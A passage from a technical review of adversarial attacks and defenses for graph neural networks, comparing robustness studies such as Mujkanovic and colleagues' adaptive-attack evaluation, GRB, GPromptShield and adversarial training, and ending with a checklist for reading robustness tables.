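where the first sum runs over the links, $d_i$ is the degree of node $i$, and $f_i^{(0)}$ is its value before any mixing with neighbors. The second term keeps each node close to that starting value. Each layer of the network takes one step toward the solution:

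1. Compute the difference $y$ across every link.
2. Give the link the weight $\frac{1}{2y} - \frac{1}{2\gamma}$, or zero if $y$ is at least $\gamma$.
3. Replace each node's value with a weighted average of its neighbors' current values and its own starting value.

In the earlier example, with true neighbors at −0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, two false neighbors at −5 moved the median to −0.05. If we leave out the second term and the degrees, RUNG's penalty with $\gamma = 3$ has its minimum at both 0.1 and 0.3. These values are positive, so the class doesn't change.

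But an attacker who knows the threshold can choose closer neighbors. If the two false neighbors are at −0.5, the penalty is smallest at −0.2, and the class changes. Distant outliers are the easiest for a threshold to remove, and Hou and colleagues used such outliers in the simulation that illustrates their method. The true points lay around (0, 0) and the outliers around (8, 8), more than 11 standard deviations away. RUNG's estimator stayed near the true center, while the estimate based on the absolute penalty drifted.

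Hou and colleagues found RUNG significantly more robust than earlier models on real graphs, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. They attacked the defended models directly, which is stronger evidence than most new defenses have had. However, the Soft Median also passed its designers' adaptive tests before a better attack lowered the estimate of its robustness. RUNG has a similar weak point. A candidate edge between nodes that differ by more than $\gamma$ has zero weight and therefore almost no gradient. A tester could raise $\gamma$ during the search to get gradient information about those edges, then restore it for the final test.

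### Why robust estimators held up better than filters

An edge that gets past a filter such as Jaccard pruning has its full effect. With a robust estimator, the attacker has to trade evasion against damage, because a false neighbor closer to the true ones gets more weight but moves the result less. The attacker can still succeed by adding enough false neighbors, which fits the gradual decline in the table of global attacks.

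GNNGuard doesn't have this conflict because its weights are nearly equal above the cut-off. It also compares each neighbor only with the target, whereas a median uses the whole neighborhood to determine what is typical.

The PageRank step accounts for a large part of the Soft Median's gain. In the global attacks on Cora ML, PageRank alone provided about a third of the improvement over the GCN at a 5 percent budget, 37 percent at a 10 percent budget, and two thirds when the attacker could change as many edges as the graph contained. In the attacks on single nodes, its share varied widely between graphs. On Cora ML, switching from the GCN to PPRGo lowered the attack success rate by 37.5 percentage points, and adding the Soft Median lowered it by another 16.6. On Products, the reductions were 4.2 and 70 points. Switching to PPRGo changes more than the PageRank weights, so these figures only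 roughly separate the effect of PageRank from that of the Soft Median.

The two parts also depend on each other. Geisler and colleagues say that the Soft Median would lose much of its robustness without PageRank, so the remaining gain is not what the median would achieve alone. TWIRLS and ElasticGNN provide some evidence that PageRank preprocessing isn't essential, because they matched the Soft Median without it. But both repeatedly pull each node back toward its starting value, much as PageRank gives the node itself a fixed weight. A direct test would run the Soft Median with and without PageRank, tune the temperature for each version, and attack both with the gradient repair described above.

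## What seven defenses retained under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues tested seven defenses under adaptive attack in a study presented at NeurIPS 2022, and only Soft-Median-GDC and GRAND kept a lead over a tuned GCN. How much that lead matters, and how much we can infer about untested defenses from the failures of the other five, depends on how they chose, tuned and attacked the seven.

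### Choosing the seven

*Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic et al., 2022) sorts 49 published defenses into classes and picks one from each class it tests, usually the most cited with public code. The exception is preprocessing, from which it picks two popular methods that work on unrelated principles.

| Class | Published | Tested |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning the graph before training | 7 | Jaccard pruning, SVD-GCN |
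| Learning the graph during training | 4 | Pro-GNN |
| Robust training, such as training on attacked graphs | 10 | none |
| Other changes to training | 10 | GRAND |
| Edge weights set by a rule | 5 | GNNGuard |
| Edge weights from a probabilistic model | 6 | RGCN |
| Robust estimators | 4 | Soft-Median-GDC |
| Miscellaneous | 3 | none |

The seven defenses were chosen before any experiments were run, and the study reports results for every defense it tested, so the weak ones weren't singled out. But the study covers only seven of 49 defenses, and 13 of the 49 belong to classes from which it tested none.

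### Attacks and tuning

The experiments used Cora ML and Citeseer, each split at random five times into 10 percent of nodes for training, 10 percent for validation and 80 percent for testing. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested every defense against global and local attacks, both as evasion and as poisoning, even if its designers had considered only one of these settings. Global budgets went up to 15 percent of all edges. For local attacks, they drew 120 target nodes per split, 20 each with 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 to 10, and 15 to 25 links. The attacker could make up to twice as many changes as the target had links.

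"Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?" compares two estimates of each defense's robustness. The adaptive estimate comes from attacks built for that defense, and the non-adaptive estimate comes from attacks computed on an ordinary GCN and then transferred to the defense. For global attacks, the transferred attack was whichever of several did the most damage to the GCN at each budget, so even the non-adaptive test was harder than most of those in the papers that proposed the defenses.

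The local poisoning test, which targeted single nodes, was more lenient. It only retrained the defenses on graphs from evasion attacks, without computing an attack through the training run. A dedicated poisoning attack might well have done more damage.

Many defenses performed poorly with their designers' own settings, so Mujkanovic and colleagues looked for settings that kept clean accuracy constant and improved robustness to the adaptive attacks. This favors the defender, who in practice wouldn't know the attack in advance. The new settings substantially helped most of the defenses, but not GNNGuard or, on Cora ML, Soft-Median-GDC.

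They tuned the GCN in the same way, increasing its hidden layer from 16 to 64 numbers per node and its dropout rate (the share of values randomly set to zero during training) from 0.5 to 0.9. This makes it a tougher baseline than the GCN in most papers on defenses. The comparison is still fair, because anyone running a GCN could easily change the same settings.

### A 40 percent drop, and what was left

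The adaptive attacks lowered the robustness scores by 40 percent on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85 percent of cases. Each score is the area under the curve of accuracy against attack budget (RAUC for global attacks), so the 40 percent is a relative drop in that area, not a 40-point drop in accuracy. For example, an RAUC of 30 percent would fall to 18 percent, which means the non-adaptive estimate would be two thirds too high.

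The table gives each model's RAUC on Cora ML, in percent, under the strongest global attack built for that model. An undefended GCN has an RAUC well above zero, so a defense that keeps 60 percent of its score may still be useless.

| Model | Poisoning | Evasion |
|---|---|---|
| GCN, undefended | 12 | 21 |
| Jaccard pruning | 10 | 18 |
| SVD-GCN | 2 | 2 |
| Pro-GNN | 10 | 21 |
| GRAND | 13 | 23 |
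| GNNGuard | 10 | 15 |
| RGCN | 11 | 22 |
| Soft-Median-GDC | 12 | 29 |

Under evasion attacks, three of the seven defenses did worse than the undefended GCN, which matches the study's summary that almost half did. Under poisoning, five appear to do worse, but the GCN's 12 percent overstates its robustness, since a graph built to attack Pro-GNN reduced it to 10 percent. Compared with 10 percent, only SVD-GCN does clearly worse, while GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC do two or three points better.

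Soft-Median-GDC's result under evasion is the only large gain in the table. The differences in accuracy are also modest. When attacks change 2.5 percent of edges for poisoning or 5 percent for evasion, all models except SVD-GCN are within about six points of each other, based on values read off a plot.

The study reports local attacks only in plots, without printed scores. Most defenses gained little or nothing over the GCN, and the largest budgets misled the models on nearly every target. Mujkanovic and colleagues also found that a target's degree made no difference when the budget was proportional to it. For example, one change misled the models on about the same share of one-link nodes as five changes did on five-link nodes. This supports the suspicion that well-connected nodes resisted attack in Ngo and colleagues' tests partly because the budget was fixed.

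The results also depended on the graph. GRAND was a good choice on Citeseer but less so on Cora ML, which was also harder to defend against local attacks. RAUC values were much lower on Citeseer for every model, at most about 6 or 7 percent, again read off a plot. This is probably because links add less to accuracy on Citeseer, so a GNN's accuracy under attack soon falls to that of an MLP.

Most defenses were developed on these same two graphs, and Mujkanovic and colleagues leave open whether robustness is even worse on other graphs. The node features may matter as much as the links. *Robustness in Text-Attributed Graph Learning* (2025), a benchmark on graphs whose nodes contain full text, found that the performance of both ordinary and robust GNNs depended heavily on the type of attack and on the model that turned the text into features.

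### A second team's results

Hou and colleagues repeated much of the evasion test while evaluating their own defense, RUNG. They ran PGD directly on each defended model, again with five splits of Cora ML. The table gives accuracy for six of the seven defenses. Local budgets are shares of the target's degree, and global budgets are shares of all edges.

| Model | Local, clean | Local, 50% | Local, 100% | Global, clean | Global, 10% | Global, 20% |
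|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 72.6 | 72.6 | 72.6 | 65.0 | 65.0 | 65.0 |
| GCN | 82.7 | 12.0 | 2.7 | 85.0 | 69.6 | 60.9 |
| Jaccard pruning | 81.3 | 17.3 | 4.7 | 83.7 | 68.3 | 60.0 |
| Pro-GNN | 84.7 | 21.3 | 4.0 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 63.0 |
| GRAND | 84.0 | 18.7 | 7.3 | 86.1 | 70.7 | 61.6 |
| GNNGuard | 82.7 | 30.7 | 14.0 | 83.1 | 70.2 | 63.1 |
| RGCN | 84.6 | 18.0 | 6.0 | 85.7 | 69.1 | 59.8 |
| Soft Median | 80.0 | 62.7 | 46.7 | 85.0 | 75.5 | 69.5 |

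The overall pattern is the same as in the first study. Under global attacks, every defense except the Soft Median stays within about two points of the GCN. GNNGuard does somewhat better than it did there, especially on single nodes, where it kept 30.7 percent accuracy at the 50 percent budget, compared with 12.0 percent for the GCN. The single-node figures are imprecise, though, with a standard deviation of 11.6 points for GNNGuard. An MLP would have classified 72.6 percent of the same targets correctly.

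This replication is only partly independent, because Hou and colleagues reused the first study's data splits and tuning procedure. They were also promoting their own defense, so they may have had less reason to find the best settings for competing defenses.

### Were the more accurate models really more robust?

On Cora ML, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that defenses with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC. Image classifiers, by contrast, tend to lose clean accuracy as they become more robust. If graph neural networks really lacked this trade-off, a defender could make them more robust without losing clean accuracy.

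Part of the relationship comes from the score itself, since the RAUC curve starts at the clean accuracy. If a model loses accuracy in a straight line, the area between its curve and the MLP's accuracy is a triangle, which grows with the square of the initial gap when the rate of loss is fixed. A model that starts 21 points above the MLP therefore scores about 10 percent higher than one that starts 20 points above it and loses accuracy at the same rate ($21^2/20^2 = 1.10$), although the attack hurts both equally.

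The sample has only eight models, and the tuning deliberately favored settings that were both accurate and robust. More fundamentally, most of these defenses had little robustness, so they could not show much of a trade-off between robustness and accuracy. Mujkanovic and colleagues say that stronger defenses might reveal one.

Hou and colleagues tested 18 GNNs under global attack and found signs of a tradeoff between clean accuracy and robustness. Three of the four models that were most accurate on the clean graph were among the five least accurate once 20 percent of the edges had changed. RUNG was the most robust at that budget, with 71.8 percent accuracy, but its clean accuracy of 84.6 percent was slightly below the GCN's. Lowering RUNG's threshold improved robustness but could slightly reduce clean accuracy. Lowering the Soft Medoid's temperature had a similar effect.

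### Objections to the study

The white-box tests may be harsher than anything a defense meets in practice. Mujkanovic and colleagues agree that transfer attacks also matter for security, but they argue that a model that withstands the strongest attacks is less likely to have weaknesses left for a real attacker to find. This justifies testing against the worst case, though a defense that fails may still be useful in practice. Jaccard pruning, for example, might help an operator who expects attackers to use only generic tools. It would depend on attackers never learning about the filter, because a short adaptation is enough to defeat it.

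Mujkanovic and colleagues used small graphs because most of the defenses can't run on much larger ones, and their single test on the arXiv graph covered only a version of Jaccard pruning. The study is therefore strong evidence about small citation graphs but much weaker evidence about large or heterophilous ones.

The study's largest gap is adversarial training, meaning training on attacked graphs, and its results can't be extended to this class of defenses. Mujkanovic and colleagues give three reasons for leaving it out. First, it needs a clean graph to start from, and if the defender's graph is already poisoned, training on variations of it might reinforce the attack. Second, an adaptive poisoning attack would have to differentiate through every attack computed during training, which takes enormous resources. Third, they considered it an open question whether adversarial training worked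 on graphs at all, since earlier gains had come from additions such as self-training, where a second model learns from labels guessed by the first. The first two reasons apply only to poisoning, so they don't explain why the researchers also left it out of the evasion tests.

The study compares upper bounds on robustness, not true values. Mujkanovic and colleagues argue that this favors the defenses. Many researchers have spent years designing attacks on the GCN, while each defense faced one team's adaptations. The GCN's upper bound is therefore probably closer to its true robustness, and a defense with the same bound may be less robust.

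EvA later weakened this argument by doing far more damage to the GCN than the best gradient attack, which showed that the GCN's estimated robustness had been much too high. Still, better attacks can only lower these estimates, so the finding that the low-scoring defenses are broken would stand. The rankings are less certain, particularly where the scores differ by only a point or two.

### Graph foundation models in 2026

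The same weakness in testing has since appeared in newer models. A graph foundation model is pretrained to handle graphs from many fields, such as citations, shopping and social networks, by converting each one into a shared internal representation. In *Attacking Graph Foundation Models Through Their Shared Representation*, Kumar and Mishra (2026) attacked six of these models after training and then tried four defenses.

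Two of the defenses worked only briefly or partially. Standardization rescales the representation before the model processes it, and smoothing averages predictions over random noise. The table shows the percentage of clean accuracy that the attacks removed.

| Defense | Model | No defense | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standardization | GraphAny | 38 | 11 | 39 |
| Smoothing | GraphAny | 38 | 19 | 31 |
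| Smoothing | GFT | 49 | 68 | 72 |
| Low-rank SVD | OpenGraph | 15 | 6 | not run |

Standardization appeared very effective until the attacker took gradients through it. The attacker countered smoothing by averaging the gradient over 32 random draws, the usual way to attack a randomized defense, and this restored most of the attack's damage. Smoothing made GFT perform worse even without an adaptive attacker. GFT replaces each node's representation with the nearest entry in a fixed list, and the added noise pushed some nodes to the wrong entry.

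The low-rank filter reduced OpenGraph's clean accuracy from 61 to 42 percent, which made the filter unusable before any adaptive test. OpenGraph already uses a low-rank decomposition of the same adjacency matrix, so the filter keeps the patterns that the attack changes. The fourth defense, which retrained GFT to keep the list entries further apart, increased the loss of accuracy under an ordinary attack from 46 to 59 percent. Kumar and Mishra conclude that none of the defenses survives an adaptive attacker, but two of them failed without one, and smoothing on GraphAny kept a small benefit.

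These attacks also differ from those in the 2022 study. The attack on GraphAny changes node features, and the one on GFT changes internal values that an outsider couldn't set by editing the graph. Only the attack on OpenGraph changes edges. On Pubmed with a 20 percent budget, it removed 30 percent of OpenGraph's accuracy, while a PGD attack transferred from a plain GCN removed 63 percent, which suggests the direct attack could be improved. Kumar and Mishra count a model as broken if it loses more than half its accuracy, and report that their attacks on the input broke three of the six. OpenGraph would be a fourth if the transferred attack were counted.

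Detecting attacks worked better than resisting them. Kumar and Mishra modeled what clean representations look like and flagged inputs whose representations differed greatly from them. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a random attacked input looks more unusual than a random clean one, so 50 percent is chance. Against ordinary attacks, the AUC was 100 percent for both GraphAny and GFT. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of clean inputs, the test caught every such attack on these two models.

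They then penalized the attacker for straying from the clean data. The AUC fell to about 87 percent on GFT and 74 percent on GraphAny. On GraphAny, pushing detection toward chance also weakened the attack, reducing the accuracy loss from 37 to 12 percent. The detector did poorly on ZeroG, a model that represents nodes by their text, where it had an AUC of 66 percent and caught only 8 percent of attacks. Its AUC on ZeroG rose to 92 percent under the attack that was meant to be adaptive. That attack had failed to adapt, since an attacker could have avoided detection better by using the ordinary version.

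## Why tests on graphs perturbed in advance misled

Most of the defenses that failed in 2022 had done well in the papers that introduced them, which used similar tests. In these tests, someone runs Nettack or Metattack once on a plain GCN and saves the altered graph, and researchers then test new defenses on the saved copy. DeepRobust, a software library of attacks and defenses, distributes such graphs, so a team with a new defense doesn't have to run an attack.

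These files stay in use for years. Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on RGDM reports accuracies on Cora under Metattack of 47.5 percent for the GCN and 69.7 percent for Pro-GNN. Jin and colleagues published the same two figures in 2020, so either the attacked graph or the scores themselves were probably six years old.

Mujkanovic and colleagues found that transfer attacks were so common in graph research that authors often didn't mention using one. When a paper listed only PGD as its attack, this almost always meant running PGD against a plain GCN and then testing the defense on the resulting perturbed graph.

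### How a saved graph flatters a defense

The overestimate arises in five steps:

1. Someone attacks a plain GCN with Nettack or Metattack, which mostly link nodes with dissimilar features.
2. A researcher compares the attacked graph with the clean one and notices this trait.
3. The researcher builds a defense that removes or weakens edges with the trait.
4. The test uses edges from the same attack, or from another attack on the same GCN, and the defense removes most of them.
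5. A real attacker would now choose different edges, but the saved graph never changes.

The defense faces a much smaller attack than the one listed in the table. Suppose a file contains 253 false edges, which is 5 percent of the edges in the smaller version of Cora ML, and 90 percent of them join papers with no words in common. Jaccard pruning deletes about 228 of these edges before training. The model then trains with only 25 false edges, or 0.5 percent, but the paper reports its accuracy "under a 5 percent attack". An attacker who knew the pruning rule would get all 253 edges past it.

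Mujkanovic and colleagues describe a similar problem with defenses that add terms to the training loss, as Pro-GNN does. An attacker can add the same terms to the attack loss and search for changes that the defense doesn't penalize. A graph perturbed in advance contains such changes only by chance.

Reusing the same file makes the problem worse. If researchers choose a defense's design and settings by its accuracy on that file, they partly fit the defense to it. A high score on it is then even weaker evidence that the defense withstands other attacks.

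### The Graph Robustness Benchmark

*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (GRB), published by Zheng, Zou and colleagues in 2021, set common rules for attackers and defenders and opened a public leaderboard. It covers only evasion. Defenders train on a clean graph that doesn't contain the test nodes. Attackers see the whole graph except the test labels and may query the model a limited number of times, but they don't know what kind of model or defense they face. The gradient attacks therefore use a substitute model and transfer the result to the target model. Attackers either change existing edges or inject new nodes with a limited number of links.

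In a 2020 competition on injected nodes, defenders had the genuine test nodes during training, so they could memorize them and recognize every new node as injected. Keeping the test nodes out of training prevents this.

GRB also uses larger graphs than most studies, with up to 659,574 nodes, and runs every attack against every defense. A defense's overall score gives the most weight to its accuracy under the attack that lowered it most. With five attacks and one run without an attack, that accuracy gets 67 percent of the weight.

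The leaderboard for the largest graph shows the limits of this approach. The top entry, a GAT trained on attacked graphs, was 67.9 percent accurate without an attack and 67.7 percent accurate under the strongest injection attack. Under three of the five attacks, its accuracy was slightly higher than with no attack. A transfer test can't show whether this model has no serious weakness or whether attacks computed on a different model fail to find it.

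Zheng and colleagues mention Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They write that a general defense should keep part of its robustness against an attacker who knows something about it. But GRB doesn't test this, and its scoring gives attackers little reason to design an attack against a particular defense. An attack's score depends mostly on the defenses that hold up best against it, so an attack that defeats one defense but barely affects the others scores poorly.

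GRB is therefore useful for comparing how well defenses resist attackers who don't know which defense they face, especially on large graphs. It can't show how well a defense would resist an attacker who has read the paper describing it.

### How much a transferred attack misses

Mujkanovic and colleagues took the strongest global attacks they had built for each of eight models (the seven defenses and the undefended GCN) and applied them to all the other models. They did this for both evasion and poisoning, which gave 16 cases. In 15 of them, the attack built for a model damaged it more than any attack built for another model. The exception was the GCN under poisoning, where a graph built to attack Pro-GNN did more damage.

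Transfer can still help an attacker. Several of the adaptive attacks started from a perturbed graph that had worked against another model, then adjusted it to the defense.

No single perturbed graph is likely to work against every defense, because the defenses have different weaknesses. Adding links to hubs broke SVD-GCN, while deleting edges was unusually useful against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft Median. An attacker can change only a limited number of edges, so each link added to a hub leaves room for one fewer deletion.

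### The unit test

Some transferred graphs still did a lot of harm, especially those built against Pro-GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues therefore published their perturbed graphs as a "unit test", a software engineering term for a quick check before more thorough testing. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *GPROMPTSHIELD*, put the collection at about 2,700 graphs. The collection covers Cora ML and Citeseer, with five data splits of each, evasion and poisoning attacks, and budgets of up to 15 percent.

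To test evasion, the tester trains the defense on the clean graph and runs it on the perturbed ones. To test poisoning, the tester trains it on each perturbed graph. The tester can then add the lowest accuracy at each budget to the envelope, next to the same figure for a tuned GCN.

Failing this test disproves a claim of worst-case robustness, because the claim covers every graph an attacker could produce within the budget. One damaging graph is enough, even if it was designed to attack a different model. The tester should first check that the defense has normal accuracy on the clean graph, since a badly trained model would also fail.

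Passing the unit test is much weaker evidence. An attacker can produce more than $10^{1100}$ different graphs by making 253 changes to a graph of 2,485 nodes. The test contains a tiny sample of them, none chosen with the new defense in mind.

Mujkanovic and colleagues considered what would happen if someone invented SVD-GCN today and tested it on their collection, minus the graphs built against it. It would partly pass, because its low-rank filter removes much of what the other attacks changed. Yet the attack designed for SVD-GCN reduced its RAUC to 2 percent. A new defense with an unusual weakness could get an equally misleading result, because the collection has no graphs built to exploit that weakness.

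### GPromptShield: adaptive attacks on other defenses

GPromptShield protects GNNs adapted by prompt tuning, a newer way of using them. The operator freezes the weights of a pretrained GNN and adapts it to a task by learning small vectors, called prompts, to add to the nodes' features. This takes only a few labels per class. Song and colleagues used five or ten.

One defense, MD-PT, gives corrective prompts to suspicious nodes. It selects nodes that have few links, differ from their neighbors, or lie on edges that a trained detector flags. The other, IA-PT, trains an MLP on the few labeled nodes, then tunes the prompts on the MLP's most confident predictions for other nodes, which is a form of self-training.

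Song and colleagues define an adaptive attack as one in which the attacker knows every detail of the defense. But their "adaptive" test used graphs from the unit test, which Mujkanovic and colleagues had built against SVD-GCN, GRAND, GNNGuard and Jaccard pruning years before GPromptShield existed. The table gives accuracy on Cora ML with ten labels per class and a GNN pretrained with GraphMAE. GPF-plus is a prompt method without a defense.

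| Method | Clean | Built against SVD-GCN | Against GRAND | Against GNNGuard | Against Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPF-plus | 71.2 | 54.0 | 38.2 | 53.8 | 45.4 |
| MD-PT | 78.3 | 44.2 | 43.9 | 45.8 | 48.3 |
| IA-PT | 72.4 | 68.1 | 65.9 | 67.1 | 68.0 |

The clean column may come from a different version of the graph, because Song and colleagues list 2,810 nodes for Cora ML, while the unit test uses the version with 2,485.

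MD-PT did worse than the undefended GPF-plus in two of the four columns, even though nobody had designed the graphs to break it. An attack designed against MD-PT would probably do more damage.

IA-PT's scores are much better but harder to interpret. Its extra labels come from an MLP, which edge changes can't affect, so some of its stability may come from the MLP. The tables don't include the MLP's own accuracy, which would show whether the graph still helps. Song and colleagues also left out the graphs built against Pro-GNN, which transfer best.

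The MD-PT paper warns in its appendix that attackers can get around defenses that rely on a fixed property of false edges, yet two of MD-PT's three selection rules are thresholds on such properties. An adaptive attacker could connect nodes of different classes that have similar features and many links, and compute gradients through the GNN, which stays frozen while the prompts change.

A theorem in the paper states that, under certain conditions, some prompt restores the model's clean output on an attacked graph. The theorem doesn't fill the gap, because its proof inverts a matrix with one row for each node and one column for each prompt. That requires as many prompts as nodes, and GPromptShield has three or four prompts.

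### The 2026 benchmark and GNNGuard's high score

Ngo and colleagues addressed a different fault in earlier tests, which was that papers used different settings, data splits and target nodes. Their benchmark took 453,461 training runs, 354,501 of them only to choose the models' settings. It includes six published attacks and a simple baseline of their own, each making one to five edge changes per target. Each attack ran afresh for every target instead of reusing one saved graph. But the published attacks in the main comparison all used a fixed substitute model, either a GCN or a simplified version of one, regardless of the defense being tested.

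The table gives the share of targets misclassified on the homophilous graphs Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, averaged over all seven attacks and over evasion and poisoning. The figures for RUNG and GCORN exclude Pubmed because those models took too long to run on it. GCORN constrains the weights of a GCN to limit how much changes to the input can affect its output.

| Defense | One change | Five changes |
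|---|---|---|
| GNNGuard | 5.5 | 17.6 |
| RUNG | 18.8 | 33.2 |
| GARNET | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| GRAND | 20.3 | 40.9 |
| GCORN | 21.1 | 34.9 |
| ElasticGNN | 23.4 | 43.9 |
| Jaccard pruning | 24.8 | 50.9 |
| RGCN | 28.8 | 55.6 |

GNNGuard does best by far, misclassifying 5.0 percent under evasion and 5.9 percent under poisoning when the attacker makes one change. This seems to contradict the 2022 study, in which GNNGuard did worse than an undefended GCN under global evasion attacks.

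One clue comes from the baseline, L1D-RND, which uses no model or gradients. For each change, it decides at random whether to add or delete a link. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and connects the target to the one with the most links. To delete one, it samples the target's neighbors and removes the link to the one whose surroundings have the largest total feature values. For 50 targets on Cora with one change each, L1D-RND took 0.17 seconds, compared with about 20 seconds for Nettack.

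L1D-RND was the weakest of the seven attacks on average against undefended models for the same graphs, but against defended models it was the strongest in 19 of 45 evasion settings and 18 of 45 poisoning settings. Against GRAND, it was the strongest in 26 of 30 settings. With one change on Pubmed, it misled GNNGuard on 6.5 percent of targets under evasion, compared with 4.3 percent for the best published attack.

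Ngo and colleagues conclude that the elaborate attacks may offer less than their designers claimed. They suggest that L1D-RND works because it favors hubs and because its changes don't resemble the ones the defenses were built to counter. The results for GARNET fit this explanation. Like SVD-GCN, GARNET builds on the graph's largest singular components, and L1D-RND was the second-best attack on it.

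When near-random changes beat a gradient attack, the gradient attack is probably not working properly. The published attacks chose edges that would mislead a GCN, many of them between dissimilar nodes, and GNNGuard's similarity check cut those edges. GNNGuard's low misclassification rate therefore measures how well it stops attackers who don't know about the check.

Attacking GNNGuard directly produces very different numbers. When Hou and colleagues ran PGD on it with a budget of half of each target's links, it misclassified 69.3 percent of the targets. That budget allows two changes for a paper with four links. Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard misclassified 9.3 percent of targets at two changes. The two studies chose their targets differently, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

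The scoring also favors models that discard edges, just as it would favor an MLP, which ignores them. On the heterophilous graph Chameleon, GNNGuard got a perfect score because it deleted every edge.

Ngo and colleagues wanted to test a practical setting in which neither attacker nor defender knows the other's method, and they explicitly exclude attacks designed around a particular defense. GNNGuard's result is useful evidence for an operator who expects only generic attacks.

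### Did adapting the attack make little difference?

Ngo and colleagues also ran an adaptive version of PR-BCD, which takes its gradients from the defended model. Its results differed only marginally from those of the version that uses a fixed GCN. If this holds generally, years of transfer tests are more trustworthy than the 2022 study suggests. The table gives the percentage of targets misclassified on Cora under evasion.

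| Edge changes | RGCN, fixed | RGCN, adaptive | ElasticGNN, fixed | ElasticGNN, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.4 | 27.7 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| 2 | 58.0 | 49.3 | 32.0 | 30.7 |
| 3 | 62.0 | 56.1 | 41.6 | 37.9 |
| 5 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 50.4 | 50.1 |

Against RGCN, the adaptive attack did less damage than the transferred attack at every budget in the table, by almost nine points at two changes. An attacker who knows the defense can still use the transferred attack, so knowing the defense can't make the best available attack weaker. The adaptive search must have missed changes that the transferred attack found. This is one of the symptoms of faulty gradients that Athalye and colleagues listed for image classifiers, and it means the attack needs repair or tuning.

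Ngo and colleagues ran this comparison only on RGCN and ElasticGNN, neither of which has a hard filter that deletes edges. A change that works on a GCN still reaches the averaging step in both, so it should transfer fairly well. They didn't test GNNGuard or Jaccard pruning, where an attacker has the most to gain from knowing the rule, so the small differences don't show whether GNNGuard's 5 percent would hold under an attack designed for it.

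### A checklist for reading a robustness table

1. On which model did the authors compute the changes? If the paper gives only a name such as Metattack or PGD, assume an undefended GCN.
2. If the paper calls an attack adaptive, which defense did the attacker adapt to? Look for an explanation of how the attack gets past this particular defense, including any changes to its gradients.
3. How do defenses that are already broken score in the same table? If Jaccard pruning or SVD-GCN does well, the attack is too weak to support a claim about the new defense.
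4. Does a random, one-step or transferred attack beat the main attack? If so, the main attack needs more work.
5. Does accuracy ever rise as the budget grows, or exceed accuracy on the clean graph? If so, use the lower figure.
6. Does the table include an MLP, a tuned GCN and clean accuracy for every model? Without them, a model that ignores the links can look like a successful defense.
7. Did the authors run the competing methods themselves? Scores copied from older papers may come from other splits, settings or versions of the graph.
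8. How many edges could the attacker change, at which nodes, and before or after training? A result for one of these settings doesn't carry over to the others.

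## Training on attacked graphs

Adversarial training had worked for image classifiers when most other defenses failed, so it was an obvious defense to try on graphs. Mujkanovic and colleagues left it out of their 2022 study. Gosch and colleagues later traced most of the gain in early results on graphs to a flaw in the tests. Their corrected version of adversarial training is one of the strongest defenses against evasion on small graphs, though a good part of its advantage comes from things other than training on attacked graphs.

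### The objective and the training loop

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss on the clean graph. Adversarial training looks for weights with a low loss on the worst graph the attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{\tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G)}\ \sum_{i=1}^{m} \ell\left(f_\theta(\tilde{G})_i,\, y_i\right).$$

Here $G$ is the clean training graph with its features, $\mathcal{B}(G)$ is the set of graphs within the attacker's budget, and $m$ is the number of labeled nodes. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly, so training alternates between the two sides:

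1. Train on the clean graph for a few rounds. Gosch and colleagues used ten.
2. Attack the current model, for instance with 20 gradient steps, to get an altered training graph.
3. Take one gradient step on the weights to lower the loss on that altered graph.
4. Attack the validation nodes in the same way, and save the weights if the loss is the lowest so far.
5. Throw the altered graph away and go back to step 2.

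The new attack in every round matters because the model would otherwise learn to resist one fixed set of false edges.

Xu and colleagues were the first to train a GNN this way with PGD. When the attack changed 5 percent of edges, this training reduced the GCN's error from 28.0 to 22.0 percent on Cora and from 36.0 to 32.2 percent on Citeseer, with no loss of clean accuracy. They also varied the attack budget used in training. The table gives error rates on Cora, in percent.

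| Edges changed in the test | Ordinary training | Trained at 5% | Trained at 10% | Trained at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.1 | 18.2 | 19.0 | 21.3 |
| 5% | 27.9 | 22.0 | 23.9 | 26.5 |
| 10% | 32.7 | 32.1 | 26.4 | 31.0 |
| 20% | 40.2 | 40.1 | 36.3 | 33.5 |

The model trained at 5 percent had almost no advantage once the attacker could change 10 percent. Training at 20 percent protected best against the largest attack, but it lowered clean accuracy by three points and helped much less against small attacks. Xu and colleagues recommended 10 percent. Their attack used cross-entropy, which uses the attack budget inefficiently, so all the error rates under attack are probably too low.

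### A lookup table with perfect robustness

These experiments were transductive, so the clean test nodes and their links were already in the training graph. Gosch and colleagues showed that this makes the problem trivial. Take any GNN $f_\theta$ and store the clean graph $G$ alongside it. At test time, ignore whatever graph arrives and run the GNN on the stored one:

$$\tilde{f}_\theta(\tilde{G}) = f_\theta(G) \quad \text{for every } \tilde{G} \in \mathcal{B}(G).$$

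Write $L_{0/1}$ for the number of test nodes a model misclassifies on the clean graph, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ for the number on the worst graph in $\mathcal{B}(G)$. Proposition 1 states that

$$L_{0/1}(f_\theta) = L_{0/1}(\tilde{f}_\theta) = L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta).$$

The model with the stored graph is exactly as accurate as the original, and no attack changes any of its answers, because the GNN never receives the attacker's graph.

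Proposition 2 adds that this model is an optimal solution to the adversarial training problem. It assumes that $\theta^*$ minimizes the clean error and that the attacker is allowed to change nothing, so $G$ itself belongs to $\mathcal{B}(G)$. Then

$$L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_{\theta^*}) = \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(\tilde{f}_\theta) \le \min_\theta L_{\text{adv}}(f_\theta).$$

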